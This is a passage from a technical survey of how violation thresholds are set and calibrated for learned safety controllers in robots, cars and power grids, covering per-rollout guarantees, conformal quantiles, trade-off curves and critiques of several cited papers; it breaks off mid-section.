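A rate per step can look harmless and still be very bad per rollout. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a violation and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a rollout of 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.005%.

Steps are rarely independent, and violations tend to come in bursts. A controller that violates its safety condition at every step of one rollout in a thousand, and at no other steps, has a violation rate of 0.1% per step and only 0.1% per rollout. If the engineer doesn't know how violations cluster, the only safe upper limit on the rate per rollout is the sum of the rates for each step. For a rollout of 1,000 steps, that is 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, which is uninformative. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints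 for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, derives an additive bound of this kind, which grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

Safety requirements differ in the same way. Tomashevskiy distinguishes hard constraints, which must hold at every step, from chance constraints, which limit the probability of a violation, and from expected-cost constraints, which limit the average total cost. Expected-cost constraints are common in reinforcement learning, but they give little information about how many rollouts fail. If each violating step costs 1, an average cost of 0.04 per rollout could mean that 4% of rollouts have a single violating step or that one rollout in a thousand has 40.

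Some methods only guarantee a rate over a long period of operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that keeps adjusting its threshold while it runs. At each step, the filter computes a lower bound on the next safety value. The theorem guarantees that the share of past steps on which this bound held approaches 1 − α. With α = 5%, the bound may be wrong on about 50,000 of a million steps. The guarantee doesn't determine when these errors happen, so if the million steps are divided into 1,000 rollouts of equal length, the errors could fill 50 entire rollouts or occur 50 times in each. A wrong bound doesn't necessarily mean a collision, since the robot may still be able to recover.

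Failures can also cluster across machines. Luo and colleagues' guarantee for their driver warnings applies to each dangerous situation separately, so many warnings could still fail together. They consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely be in more than one collision. It's less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, although Luo and colleagues found little correlation between failures in two sets of real driving data.

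### Splitting the target or scoring the worst step

One common way to get a guarantee for a whole rollout from errors at single steps is to split the target violation level, α, across the steps. Lindemann and colleagues divide α by the number of steps and compute a separate quantile for each step. The probability that any step's error exceeds its quantile is then at most α, however the errors are correlated. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also suggests adding up the per-step probabilities as one way to bound a whole trajectory.

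Splitting the target across time steps takes a lot of data. If a planner forecasts 20 steps ahead and the overall target is 5%, each step has a target of 0.25%, which needs at least 399 calibration rollouts. For 1,000 steps, the target per step is 0.005% and the minimum is 19,999 rollouts. The margins are also wider than necessary if the same few rollouts cause the large errors at every step, because summing the violation rates counts those rollouts once per step.

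The other way is to give each rollout a single score, its worst error over all steps, as with the braking car. The engineer then needs only one quantile, and 19 rollouts are enough for an average guarantee of 5%, whether a rollout has 20 steps or 1,000. The steps within a rollout don't have to be independent, because each rollout counts as one observation.

The worst-step score has its own weakness. Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look. If a typical error is 0.1 m one step ahead and 2 m twenty steps ahead, the worst error in a rollout will nearly always come from the last few steps. The planner would then have to use a margin of around 2 m even for the next step. Dividing each error by a typical error for its step fixes this:

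rollout score = largest value of (error at step t) / s(t) over all steps

margin at step t = s(t) × threshold

where s(t) is the typical error t steps ahead. The planner now has a small margin for the near future and a large one for the distant future, with a single guarantee for all of them.

*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) finds weights of this kind by numerical optimisation. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) extends the score to planners that make a new forecast at every step. The extended score includes every pair of a time when the planner makes a forecast and a time which that forecast covers.

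The weights must be fitted to different rollouts from those that supply the quantile. Otherwise the weights depend on the logged rollouts but not on the new one, and the scores are no longer exchangeable. The 2023 paper therefore divides its calibration data into two parts. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) gives the same warning about a constant in its score, where the score covers the worst moment in continuous time rather than only the logged instants. An engineer with 100 rollouts could use 40 for the weights and 60 for the threshold. Sixty is more than enough for a 5% target and far fewer than splitting the target would require.

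### A threshold for changes in the surroundings

A quantile rule can also apply to how much a robot's surroundings are about to change. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes this for controllers that keep learning while they operate. Such a controller may adapt in time to a small change in traffic but have a burst of violations after a large one. The method tries to predict when a change will be too large and to make the controller more cautious before it happens.

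The test is a simulated car merging onto a highway. The traffic switches between regimes that differ in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise. A neural network condenses the most recent steps into a list of numbers, the context, and a second network forecasts the context ten updates ahead. The distance between the forecast and the current context is the predicted shift, A. The capacity threshold C comes from logged shifts:

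C = quantile at level q of all A after which the average violation rate over the next 1,000 steps was at most η

The tolerance η decides which shifts count as recovered, and q decides how far up the sorted list of recovered shifts the threshold lies. During operation, the controller computes a feasibility ratio

ρ = A / (C + ε)

with a tiny ε to avoid division by zero. When ρ is above 1, the limit on the risk score falls from its normal value τ₀ to

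τ = τ₀ − λ × max(0, ρ − 1)

where λ sets how quickly it falls. For example, with C = 2, τ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, a predicted shift of 3 gives a ratio of 1.5 and lowers the limit to 0.3. The controller would then reject an action with a risk score of 0.4 that it would accept in steady traffic. It takes the least risky acceptable action instead, or a fallback if there is none. The ratio can also affect learning, through a penalty on the reward that grows with the excess of ρ over 1 and with the predicted risk.

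A lower q gives a lower C and therefore earlier intervention, unlike the braking car's margin, where a lower value means later braking. Tomashevskiy explains that lower values of q are more conservative, but inconsistently calls the chosen value both a "conservative quantile" and a "high quantile".

### Recovered shifts and the failures left out

The main problem with the capacity threshold is that it uses only shifts from which the controller recovered. With q = 0.9, about 90% of recovered shifts are no larger than C. But the engineer needs to know what fraction of shifts no larger than C will end in recovery, which the quantile doesn't give.

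Suppose the log has 100 shifts, 80 with a recovery and 20 without, and the size of a shift is unrelated to the outcome. With q = 0.9, the threshold allows 72 of the recovered shifts and 18 of the others, so 20% of the allowed shifts end without a recovery. With q = 0.5, it allows 40 and 10, and the share is still 20%, as it is for every other value of q. Lowering q makes the controller intervene more often without making the remaining shifts any safer.

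Of the four rates, 1 − q is a false-alarm rate, the share of recoverable shifts that trigger an unnecessary intervention, much like the percentages in the alarm by Seo and colleagues. The rule works well if larger shifts are harder to recover from, which is plausible, but it discards the failures that would show when they aren't. Tomashevskiy proves that, under a smoothness assumption, an upper bound on the violation probability grows with the size of the shift, but the actual probability could stay flat while the bound grows.

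The engineer could instead use the 20 failures and intervene whenever a predicted shift is at least as large as the smallest of them. By the quantile rule, a new shift that the controller can't recover from would then have a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of being let through. Here the controller would intervene on about 95% of all shifts, so the engineer would see that shift size is useless as a warning.

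### The meaning of the tolerance η

The tolerance η determines whether a logged shift counts as recovered, and doesn't limit future violations. At η = 5%, a shift counts as recovered even if 50 of the next 1,000 steps had violations.

Raising η lets more shifts onto the list of recovered shifts. Take five logged shifts of sizes 1 to 5, followed by violation rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 9%, and let q be 0.8. With η = 3%, only the two smallest count as recovered, and C is 2. With η = 5%, C is 3, and with η = 10% it is 4. Raising η from 3% to 10% therefore doubles the change that the controller accepts without extra caution, even though q stays the same. It also weakens the standard for recovery, since a shift with 90 violations in 1,000 steps now meets it. If the badly handled shifts had been small, raising η could have lowered C.

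Because q and η work together, a reader needs both values to judge the method, but Tomashevskiy gives neither. In the list of settings, Tomashevskiy describes q only as a high quantile of recoverable shifts and η as a "validation-selected target violation level", and no experiment varies either. It is also unclear where the logged shifts came from. Tomashevskiy writes that C comes from training rollouts, that q was selected on calibration rollouts, and that the quantile is a "validation-set rule". These could be three datasets or a single dataset described in three ways. If they are the same, the controller's recovery record may look better than it would on new rollouts.

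### Results with ten random seeds

Tomashevskiy compared four versions of the controller, each trained for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds. The baseline has neither the reward penalty nor the shield, which is the part that rejects risky actions. The other versions have one or both. The results are violation rates per step, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step window | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
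|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.90% ± 0.69 | 8.40% ± 0.39 | 6.98% ± 0.54 |
| Reward penalty only | 5.60% ± 2.18 | 4.15% ± 2.67 | 5.98% ± 0.54 |
| Shield only | 5.10% ± 1.18 | 3.35% ± 1.67 | 3.08% ± 0.64 |
| Both | 4.40% ± 1.03 | 5.35% ± 0.98 | 4.02% ± 0.31 |

Soon after a switch, the combined version had about a third fewer violations than the baseline, and the intervals don't overlap. Its lead over the shield alone in that column is well within the uncertainty, and the shield alone did better in the other two columns.

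It's unclear how much of this improvement is due to the capacity threshold. The shield checks every action, even when the predicted shift is small, and the baseline has no shield. A shield with a fixed risk limit would have shown what the forecasts add, but the experiment didn't include one. Tomashevskiy also acknowledges that the paper lacks a full analysis of task performance, so the fall in violations could have come with many more slow or abandoned merges.

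The switching was too fast to observe recovery. In the main experiment, the traffic has a 50% chance of changing regime at each step. A 20,000-step run therefore has about 10,000 switches, and each 1,000-step recovery window contains about 500. The windows for two switches that are two steps apart share 998 of their 1,000 steps, so the switches will almost always get the same label, whatever the size of the shifts. A run has only about 20 non-overlapping windows. If the logged shifts came from runs like these, the threshold is based on far less evidence than the same number of independent shifts would provide. Tomashevskiy concedes that further switches can fall within the windows and that the measurements don't describe recovery from an isolated switch. Even the slowest switching tested, a 1% chance of a change per step, puts about ten switches in each window.

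The table also conflicts with the paper's definitions. The first column is an average over 1,000-step windows and the second is the worst of all 1,000-step windows, so the first can't be higher than the second. Yet the version with only the reward penalty has 5.60% in the first column and 4.15% in the second, and the version with only the shield has 5.10% and 3.35%. Either the columns come from different runs or window lengths, or some of the numbers are wrong.

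Tomashevskiy's later paper on forecasting safety constraints avoids some of these problems. The traffic regime changes only between episodes, so a new regime can't interrupt the recovery from the last one. The quantile is over context forecast errors from all calibration episodes, not just the ones that went well. In that paper, α is the share of episodes in which the real context falls outside the predicted range.

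## What a stricter target costs

A stricter target lowers the violation rate by making the controller brake earlier, drive more slowly or turn some tasks away. Engineers measure this conservatism in at least four ways:

- the intervention rate, or how often the fallback takes over
- the reward lost compared with the same controller without a threshold
- the number of tasks refused or left unfinished
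- the size of the margin

These measures can disagree. Raising the braking car's margin from 1.20 m to 2.00 m has no effect on an empty road, where the forecast clearance stays above 2.00 m, but in a narrow street it may keep the car from moving at all. Average reward can hide refusals that matter a great deal to the people who needed those tasks done. A robot that does all ten tasks at 90% of full speed may earn as much as one that does nine at full speed and refuses the tenth.

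The intervention rate depends on whether the engineer counts steps or rollouts. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) describes a safety filter for a learned cruise control. In one version, the emergency action took over in 1,224 of 90,000 steps (1.4%), but those steps were spread over 140 of the 180 rollouts (78%). In 412 of the 1,224 steps, it took over because the filter's optimisation software had failed to find a solution, rather than in response to danger, so a looser target wouldn't necessarily have helped.

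More interventions don't always reduce reward. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback, and in many cases this earned more reward than either policy alone. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, found something similar with a learned controller for an electricity grid. The fallback is a slower optimisation program that takes over when the controller's neural networks disagree too much about the outcome of an action. At one setting, it took over in 75.8% of held-out rollouts and removed 90.7% of the reward shortfall in the states where the learned controller did badly. The drawback of these interventions was mostly the computing time they took.

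### A controller that always falls back

The easiest way to avoid violations is to let the fallback control the machine all the time, just as a car avoids collisions by staying parked. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent example from diagnosis, where a program that lists every possible diagnosis never omits the right one.

A violation rate of zero could come from an excellent driver or a parked car, and readers need a performance figure to tell which. Driving slowly can also distort the violation rate. At half speed, each trip takes twice as many steps, so the rate per step halves even if the car has just as many collisions per trip.

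*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) avoids this problem by plotting reward against total violations. Its simulated robots earn reward for moving forward, and in most of the tasks a violation means falling over. If a robot learned to stand still, the plot would show few violations but also almost no reward.

### The price of safety for a braking car

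Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, gives an example in which the cost of a target can be calculated exactly. A car starts each rollout at a distance D from a wall. It chooses an entry speed v, which is also its reward, and then brakes as hard as it can. Its deceleration limit θ is the same in every rollout, but the car doesn't know it. The stopping distance is v²/(2θ), so the highest safe entry speed is

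v = √(2Dθ)

Each rollout gives the car one measurement of θ, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. After n safe rollouts, the average of these measurements, θ̂, has an error with standard deviation σ/√n.

Suppose the car treats θ̂ as exact and enters at √(2Dθ̂). Its stopping distance is then

2Dθ̂ / (2θ) = D × θ̂/θ

This is greater than D whenever θ̂ is greater than θ, so the car hits the wall whenever the estimate of its braking is too high. Overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, so the probability of a violation is one half however large n is, although more data reduces how far the car overshoots.

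To do better, the car can subtract a margin m from its estimate and enter at √(2D(θ̂ − m)). It now hits the wall only if the estimate is too high by more than m, which has probability

1 − Φ(m√n/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this equal to the target δ gives

m = z × σ/√n

where z is 1.645 for δ = 5% and 3.090 for δ = 0.1%. The table uses Saligrama's values, D = 1, θ = 1 and σ = 0.3, and gives the entry speed for an estimate that happens to be exactly right.

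| Target δ | Measurements n | Margin m | Entry speed | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no margin) | any | 0 | 1.414 | 0% |
| 5% | 25 | 0.099 | 1.343 | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 25 | 0.185 | 1.276 | 9.7% |
| 5% | 400 | 0.025 | 1.397 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 400 | 0.046 | 1.381 | 2.3% |

Tightening the target fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, less than doubles the margin. Sixteen times as much data cuts the margin to a quarter, so a 0.1% target with 400 measurements slows the car less than a 5% target with 25. To keep the same margin at the stricter target, the car needs about 89 measurements instead of 25.

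In Saligrama's example, θ is known from the start to be between 0.5 and 1.5. The car can instead ignore the measurements and always assume 0.5. It then never hits the wall, but its entry speed is 1.0 and it loses 29% of the possible reward in every rollout from the first to the five-thousandth.

Stricter targets add so little margin here only because the errors follow a normal distribution with a known σ, which makes large errors extremely rare. The quantile rule doesn't require this, but it needs at least 999 rollouts for an average target of 0.1%. Forecast errors can also have large outliers, like the 2.00 m among the braking car's ten scores.

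### One rollout or all of them

The 5% in the table is an average guarantee for the next rollout only. If the car stopped updating its estimate and ran another thousand rollouts, it would hit the wall in all of them or in none.

A car that keeps updating its estimate has a new chance of error each time. With no margin, the probability that it has hit the wall at least once by its eleventh rollout is 82%. To limit the probability of ever hitting the wall to δ, Saligrama uses a larger margin. With the settings from his simulation, the formula simplifies to

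m = (σ/n) × √(2(n + 1) × ln(√(n + 1)/δ))

For δ = 5%, this gives 0.186 after 25 rollouts and 0.052 after 400. So after 25 rollouts, a 5% target for the whole future needs about the same margin as a 0.1% target for the next rollout alone.

### When more data doesn't help

The braking car gets a new measurement from every rollout, however cautiously it drives. Some systems can't learn safely in this way. Saligrama gives the example of a device that earns more reward at higher power. A healthy device can run at full power indefinitely, but running a worn one uses up a limited reserve of thermal headroom. The sensor can detect wear only while the device is running, so every test uses up some of a worn device's reserve. The controller has to stay within that reserve until it has enough evidence that the device is healthy.

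In one numerical example, all the tests that fit within the reserve together provide at most 1 unit of evidence, measured as an expected log-likelihood ratio. For a run of 1,000 rounds, Saligrama sets the allowed violation probability at one in a million, which requires about 13.8 units. His lower bound shows that every safe controller eventually loses at least 18% of the reward it could have earned from a healthy device had it known the device was healthy. Better statistics can't recover this loss, but a different sensor might, as might a reserve that refills, because the controller could then keep testing.

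### The trade-off curve

Each threshold gives a controller one violation rate and one intervention rate. This example uses the 1,000 rollouts from the previous section, 50 of which would end in a violation without a fallback, and assumes that the fallback prevents every violation it is called for. The middle threshold below comes from that section and flagged 40 of the 50 failures and 95 safe rollouts. All three thresholds are made up for illustration.

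| Limit on the risk score | Rollouts with an intervention | Violations left | Extra interventions per extra violation prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | |
| High | 45 | 25 | 1.8 |
| Middle | 135 | 10 | 6 |
| Low | 448 | 2 | 39 |
| Always intervene | 1,000 | 0 | 276 |

On a graph of violations against interventions, these five points lie on a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Intervening at random would give a straight line between the same two endpoints, and 135 random interventions would leave about 43 violations instead of 10.

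A better risk score lowers the whole curve, whereas a new threshold only moves the controller along it. A better score might, for instance, catch the same 40 failures with 15 false alarms instead of 95, reducing interventions from 135 to 55. One method may have fewer violations than another only because it intervenes more, so a fair comparison requires the same intervention rate for both, or their complete curves.

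Zhang's grid controller shows the same flattening. When the fallback took over in 61.5% of rollouts, it removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states, a measure of problems such as overloaded lines. A stricter setting raised this to 94.0%, but the fallback then took over in 75.8% of rollouts. Giving the fallback control from start to finish in the same shares of rollouts, chosen at random, would remove roughly 62% and 76% of the excess cost.

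Joshi and colleagues prove that for single decisions, a threshold rule keeps the original policy as often as any rule can under a given violation limit. But the threshold has to be on the right score:

score = risk of the normal action − risk of the fallback action

This score differs from the usual risk score when the fallback can't help. If a car will hit an obstacle whether or not it brakes, intervening doesn't reduce the number of violations, though it may make the impact milder. In experiments that included diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays, switching by a score of this kind preserved substantially more of the original decisions than switching at random.

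The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a moving robot, because each intervention changes the states the robot reaches later. Extra caution can sometimes raise the violation rate. A curve calculated from old logs is therefore only a forecast of how the controller will behave with a new threshold.

### Putting a price on violations

One way to choose a point on the curve is to decide how bad a violation is compared with an intervention, and then minimise

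expected cost = price of a violation × violation rate + price of an intervention × intervention rate

If the risk score is a true probability and the fallback always works, the best rule is to intervene whenever

risk score > price of an intervention / price of a violation

If a collision is as bad as 50 interventions, the limit on the risk score should be 2%. In the table, the low limit is then best, because going from the middle limit to the low one takes 39 interventions per violation prevented, fewer than 50. If a collision is only as bad as 20 interventions, the middle limit is best. If it is worse than 276 interventions, the engineer should always intervene, which means not using the learned controller at all.

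Prices show the engineer when extra caution is worth its cost. If a better risk score makes violations cheaper to prevent, the same prices justify preventing more of them.

Any particular price for serious harm is hard to defend. People disagree by large factors about what a death or a lasting injury is worth in money, and some reject the question. Passengers may also benefit from fewer stops while pedestrians bear more of the risk. If the candidates in the table are the only options, people who consider a violation as bad as anywhere from 6 to 39 interventions would agree on the middle limit, but someone who puts the figure at 1,000 would choose a different one.

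In reinforcement learning, the price is often a technical setting instead of an estimate of harm. Thomas and colleagues make the controller pay a penalty C at every step after it enters an unsafe state, and they calculate how large C must be for the best policy to avoid unsafe states altogether:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the longest time between the point of no return and the violation. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10 steps, C has to be above 0.106. The penalty can be this small because it continues forever. Any larger C leads to the same choice between safe and unsafe actions, so C can be set without deciding how bad an accident is.

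This argument assumes that the model is accurate, that outcomes are deterministic, and that every safe state has a safe action available. If every action carries some risk, the size of the penalty C again determines how much risk the controller takes. In the simulations, where the model was imperfect, a larger C led to fewer violations but slower learning. For one of the rival methods in the same tests, Thomas and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each robot and settled on 1,000 for two robots and 1 for the other two. Falling over isn't a thousand times worse for a simulated hopper than for a simulated humanoid, so we can learn little about harm from these settings.

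When there are several kinds of violation, the penalties also determine which kind the controller avoids. Zhang varied the penalty for voltage violations relative to that for overloaded lines. Raising the ratio from 0.75 to 2 cut the average voltage violation by about two thirds but nearly tripled overloading, with a lot of variation between runs.

### Setting a limit first

The other way is to fix the largest acceptable violation rate and then intervene as rarely as possible within it. Joshi and colleagues do this with a calibration set. For each candidate threshold, they count the rollouts (in their case, single decisions) that would end in a violation, and calculate

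(number of violations + 1)/(n + 1)

They then choose the most permissive threshold for which this is at most the limit. With a limit of 1% and the 1,000 rollouts above, the middle threshold just fails, since 11/1,001 is 1.1%. The engineer has to tighten it until only nine violations remain. If the fallback never fails and the data are exchangeable, the expected violation rate is then at most 1%. If the fallback can fail, a stricter threshold may not always reduce the count, and they prove a slightly weaker guarantee under further assumptions. If even the best fallback fails in more than 1% of cases, no threshold can meet the limit.

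A limit on violations is easier to write into a contract or a regulation than a price on them, and it doesn't require anyone to put a value on a life. The engineer can also check afterwards whether the controller meets the limit by counting violations in new rollouts.

The target violation level is often arbitrary. Thomas and colleagues chose the rival methods' risk limits by trying 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a target of 5% is usually a statistical convention. Some limits, like the 5% in Seo and colleagues' alarm, aren't on violations. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) steers a language model away from harmful text. Its α is an upper limit on unnecessary interventions, so a higher α allows more interference with the model.

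A fixed limit also gives the engineer no reason to reduce violations further, even when doing so would take few extra interventions. Joshi and colleagues' optimal policy uses the entire allowance unless the original policy already meets the limit. With a 1% limit, the engineer would stop near the middle threshold even if five more interventions could prevent all the remaining violations.

Choosing a limit doesn't avoid prices either, because every limit implies one. For the car and the wall, the implied price is the cost of a crash at which a slightly larger margin would lose as much in speed as it saved in crashes:

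implied price = σ / (v√n × φ(z))

where v is the entry speed and φ is the standard normal density. With 25 measurements, a 5% target makes sense only if a crash costs about 30% of the reward from a single perfect rollout. A 0.1% target implies a price of about ten rollouts' reward. With 400 measurements, the implied prices fall to 7% of one rollout's reward and to about 2.3 rollouts' reward, because extra safety now costs less speed. A limit that seemed reasonable when the car had little data can therefore become much too lax as the data accumulate.

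For serious harm, a limit is still the more practical starting point, because people can agree on one without first agreeing on how much weight to give the harm relative to other losses. But the engineer should calculate the weight that the limit implies. Few people would defend a 5% target for the car if they knew it implied that hitting a wall is less bad than missing one rollout.

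## How much results change when the threshold changes

The margin depends on both the target violation level and the rollouts used to compute it. An engineer who chose a 5% target might have chosen 3% instead, and another batch of rollouts would have produced a different margin for the same 5%. The engineer can measure the effect of the target by recomputing the threshold from the same log with several targets, but this doesn't show how much the margin would vary from one batch of rollouts to another.

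### The density of scores at the threshold

Both sensitivities depend on how densely the scores are packed around the threshold. Suppose that near the braking car's margin, each 10 cm of score contains 1% of all rollouts. The density f is then 0.1 per metre. Tightening the target from 5% to 4% means covering one more rollout in a hundred, which takes another 10 cm of margin. In general,

change in threshold ≈ change in α / f

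For the effect of sampling, take the true limit, which exactly a fraction α of all possible rollouts exceed. The share of logged scores above it varies from log to log, with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/n). If a log has one percentage point too many large scores, the threshold comes out about 10 cm too high, so

standard error of threshold ≈ √(α(1 − α)/n) / f

With 100 rollouts and a 5% target, the square root is 2.2 percentage points and the standard error is 22 cm.

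Since f appears in both formulas, it cancels when we compare them. Whatever the distribution of scores, replacing one log of 100 rollouts with another typically moves the threshold about as much as changing the target by 2.2 percentage points. With a log of this size, choosing between a 5% and a 4% target therefore matters less than sampling error. Sampling error shrinks to the effect of a one-point change in the target at 475 rollouts, and to the effect of a 0.1-point change at 47,500.

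These formulas are approximate and need a fairly constant density and more than a few scores above the threshold. For a single log, the binomial distribution gives an exact range without needing the density. With 100 independent rollouts, the true 5% limit lies between the 91st smallest score and the largest with 96.6% confidence. If those two scores are 0.9 m and 2.6 m, a margin of 1.3 m is a rough estimate.

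### Light and heavy tails

The density of scores falls towards the upper end, and how quickly it falls determines how far the threshold must rise to meet a stricter target. In an exponential distribution, for example, the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, it is 1/t² for t above 1, so very large scores are much more common.

| | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
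|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Threshold at 1% | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| Threshold at 0.1% | 6.9 | 31.6 |
| Standard error at 5%, 1,000 rollouts | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Standard error at 1%, 1,000 rollouts | 0.31 | 1.57 |

Dividing the target violation level by five adds 1.6 to the threshold if the scores are exponentially distributed, whatever the starting level, and multiplies it by 2.2 if they follow a Pareto distribution. In the Pareto case, lowering the target from 5% to 1% also raises the sampling error from 7% to 16% of the threshold.

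The engineer can get some indication of which case applies by reading the thresholds for 20%, 10% and 5% from the log. Roughly equal differences between successive thresholds suggest an exponential tail, and roughly equal ratios suggest a Pareto tail. This is weak evidence about a 0.1% target, since the tail may change shape beyond the largest logged score.

A gap in the scores is worse than a heavy tail. Suppose a sensor drops out in 4% of rollouts, which then score between 5 and 6 m, while all others score below 1 m. The true 5% limit is just under 1 m. But with 100 rollouts, the quantile rule uses the 96th smallest score, which is above 5 m whenever the log contains at least five dropouts, as 37% of logs do. Two engineers with the same car and target could therefore get margins of about 1 m and 5 m from different logs.

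### From the margin to the brakes

A large change in the threshold doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behaviour. If the margin rises by 10 cm, the car newly brakes at the steps where the forecast clearance lies within those 10 cm. The number of such steps depends on the density of forecast clearances, g, which has nothing to do with the density of forecast errors:

change in share of steps with braking ≈ g × change in margin ≈ (g/f) × change in α

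On an empty road, g is close to zero. In dense traffic, a 10 cm shift in the threshold might affect 3% of all steps, so lowering α by one percentage point would add three percentage points of braking. This is only a first estimate, like any forecast from old logs.

### The sweeps of 2020

Early experiments with learned risk scores varied a hand-chosen limit. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced SQRL, in which a controller samples only actions whose predicted failure probability is below a limit. They tested two limits in a simulated world where a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads to the goal and random noise disturbs every movement. Over several trials, the controller consistently took the long way round the pits with a limit of 0.05 and went straight across the bridge with a limit of 0.2.

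The experiment shows that the limit works as a control for risk, but the evidence consists of plotted paths, without violation rates for the two settings. It also shows that behaviour can change abruptly, because the controller switches from one route to the other somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2. Testing only two values can't locate the switching point, and near it a tiny change in the limit would matter more than a large change elsewhere.

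Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a risk score to overestimate danger and tested several values of χ, a limit on the probability of failure per rollout. They ran each value with four random seeds on five simulated tasks, including driving around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. Stricter limits led to fewer failures per rollout, but reward grew more slowly.

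Failures still occurred at χ = 0, mostly early in training, when the risk score was inaccurate. The reason is visible in how the method turns χ into a limit on single actions:

limit per action = (1 − γ) × (χ − average failures per rollout in the previous round)

With χ = 0 this is never above zero, so almost no action qualifies. The controller then takes the least risky of 100 candidates, which can still be dangerous. At that end of the sweep, the results depend on the risk score and no longer on the threshold.

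Thananjeyan and colleagues varied two settings of their switching rule, the risk limit and the discount factor, on a simulated arm that must lift one block without toppling its neighbours. They averaged the final success and violation counts over ten runs per setting. For a given discount factor, violations stayed relatively low and task performance held up across a range of risk limits. Rival methods that subtract a penalty for danger were more sensitive to the size of the penalty.

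Some of this stability follows from the arithmetic of discounting. A violation that is certain to happen k steps from now has a risk score of γᵏ, so the fallback starts when γᵏ is above the limit. With γ = 0.85, raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.35 shortens the warning only from eight steps to six. The discount factor has a much larger effect, which a sweep over the risk limit alone would miss. At a limit of 0.35, the warning is three steps for γ = 0.75, six for 0.85 and twenty for 0.95. Different limits can also give the same warning if the discount factors differ. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the limit to 0.3 for one navigation task, with a discount factor of 0.8, and to 0.05 for a real surgical robot, with a discount factor of 0.55. Both combinations give five steps of warning.

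Later work mainly changed how the threshold is set. When it is set from calibration data to meet a target violation rate, a sweep can also check whether the controller achieves that rate.

### Moving a calibrated threshold by 20%

Shithil and Liu varied both of their robot arm's thresholds, one on predicted risk and one on its uncertainty, by 20% in either direction. They had calibrated the thresholds on 100 rollouts but don't state the rule they used. The success rate changed by less than 8% for pulling a block from a stack, less than 9% for carrying a nut to a peg and less than 5% for plugging in a USB connector.

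These figures may not be percentage points. Shithil and Liu write "percentage points" for other differences in success, so here they may mean percentages of the original success rates, which were 81%, 67% and 83%. The bounds would then be 6.5, 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points.

On either reading, the bounds are loose compared with the results they are meant to support. SEVI, the proposed method, beat a controller with an SQRL-style risk score by 6 points on each of the two simulated tasks and by 15 points on the USB task. A threshold 20% away from the calibrated one could therefore erase the lead in simulation, but not on the real robot. Each simulated success rate comes from 100 test rollouts. If the versions with perturbed thresholds were also tested on 100 rollouts each, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a true change of 8 points would be hard to tell from no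 change.

The violation rate can also change when the success rate is stable. In the block task, removing the uncertainty limit lowered success by only 4 points, from 81% to 77%, but unsafe events during training rose by about half, from 154 to 234. Changing the limits by 20% could have had a similar effect on safety, but Shithil and Liu don't report unsafe events for those changed limits.

When a controller has both a risk limit and an uncertainty limit, raising both or lowering both tests only two settings besides the calibrated pair. It misses the case where the risk limit is too high and the uncertainty limit too low, in which one error may hide the other. Combining five values of each limit would include this case but give 25 pairs. The engineer could first replay the logged rollouts to see how often the fallback would start under each pair, and then run the robot only on pairs for which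 that frequency differs.

The effect of changing a threshold by 20% also depends on how the scores are distributed. For exponential scores with a 5% target, lowering the threshold by 20% is equivalent to raising the target to 9.1%, and raising the threshold by 20% is equivalent to lowering the target to 2.7%. For a risk score that is nearly always close to 0 or 1, lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.52 may affect hardly any actions.

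### Recent sweeps with violations and performance

Several papers from 2026 report both violations and performance over a range of settings, and they disagree on whether strictness costs anything. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a controller to limit its average cost over the worst rollouts. Narrowing that group from the worst 90% to the worst 10% improved both success and safety. This is plausible for navigation, where a robot that crashes doesn't arrive. (The setting is called α there too, but a higher value is stricter.)

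*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) shows that the effect of changing the threshold can depend on how performance is measured. The planner shrinks the free space and the goal area by a conformal margin. As the coverage target, 1 − α, rose from 30% to 90%, the share of plans that the robot completed rose from about 80% to 100%, compared with about 55% without a margin. But the planner found a plan less often at stricter targets, which the share of completed plans doesn't measure.

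In other sweeps, the differences are too small to interpret. *CoSMO* (2026) tests a robot navigation method with coverage targets of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, on 330 rollouts each:

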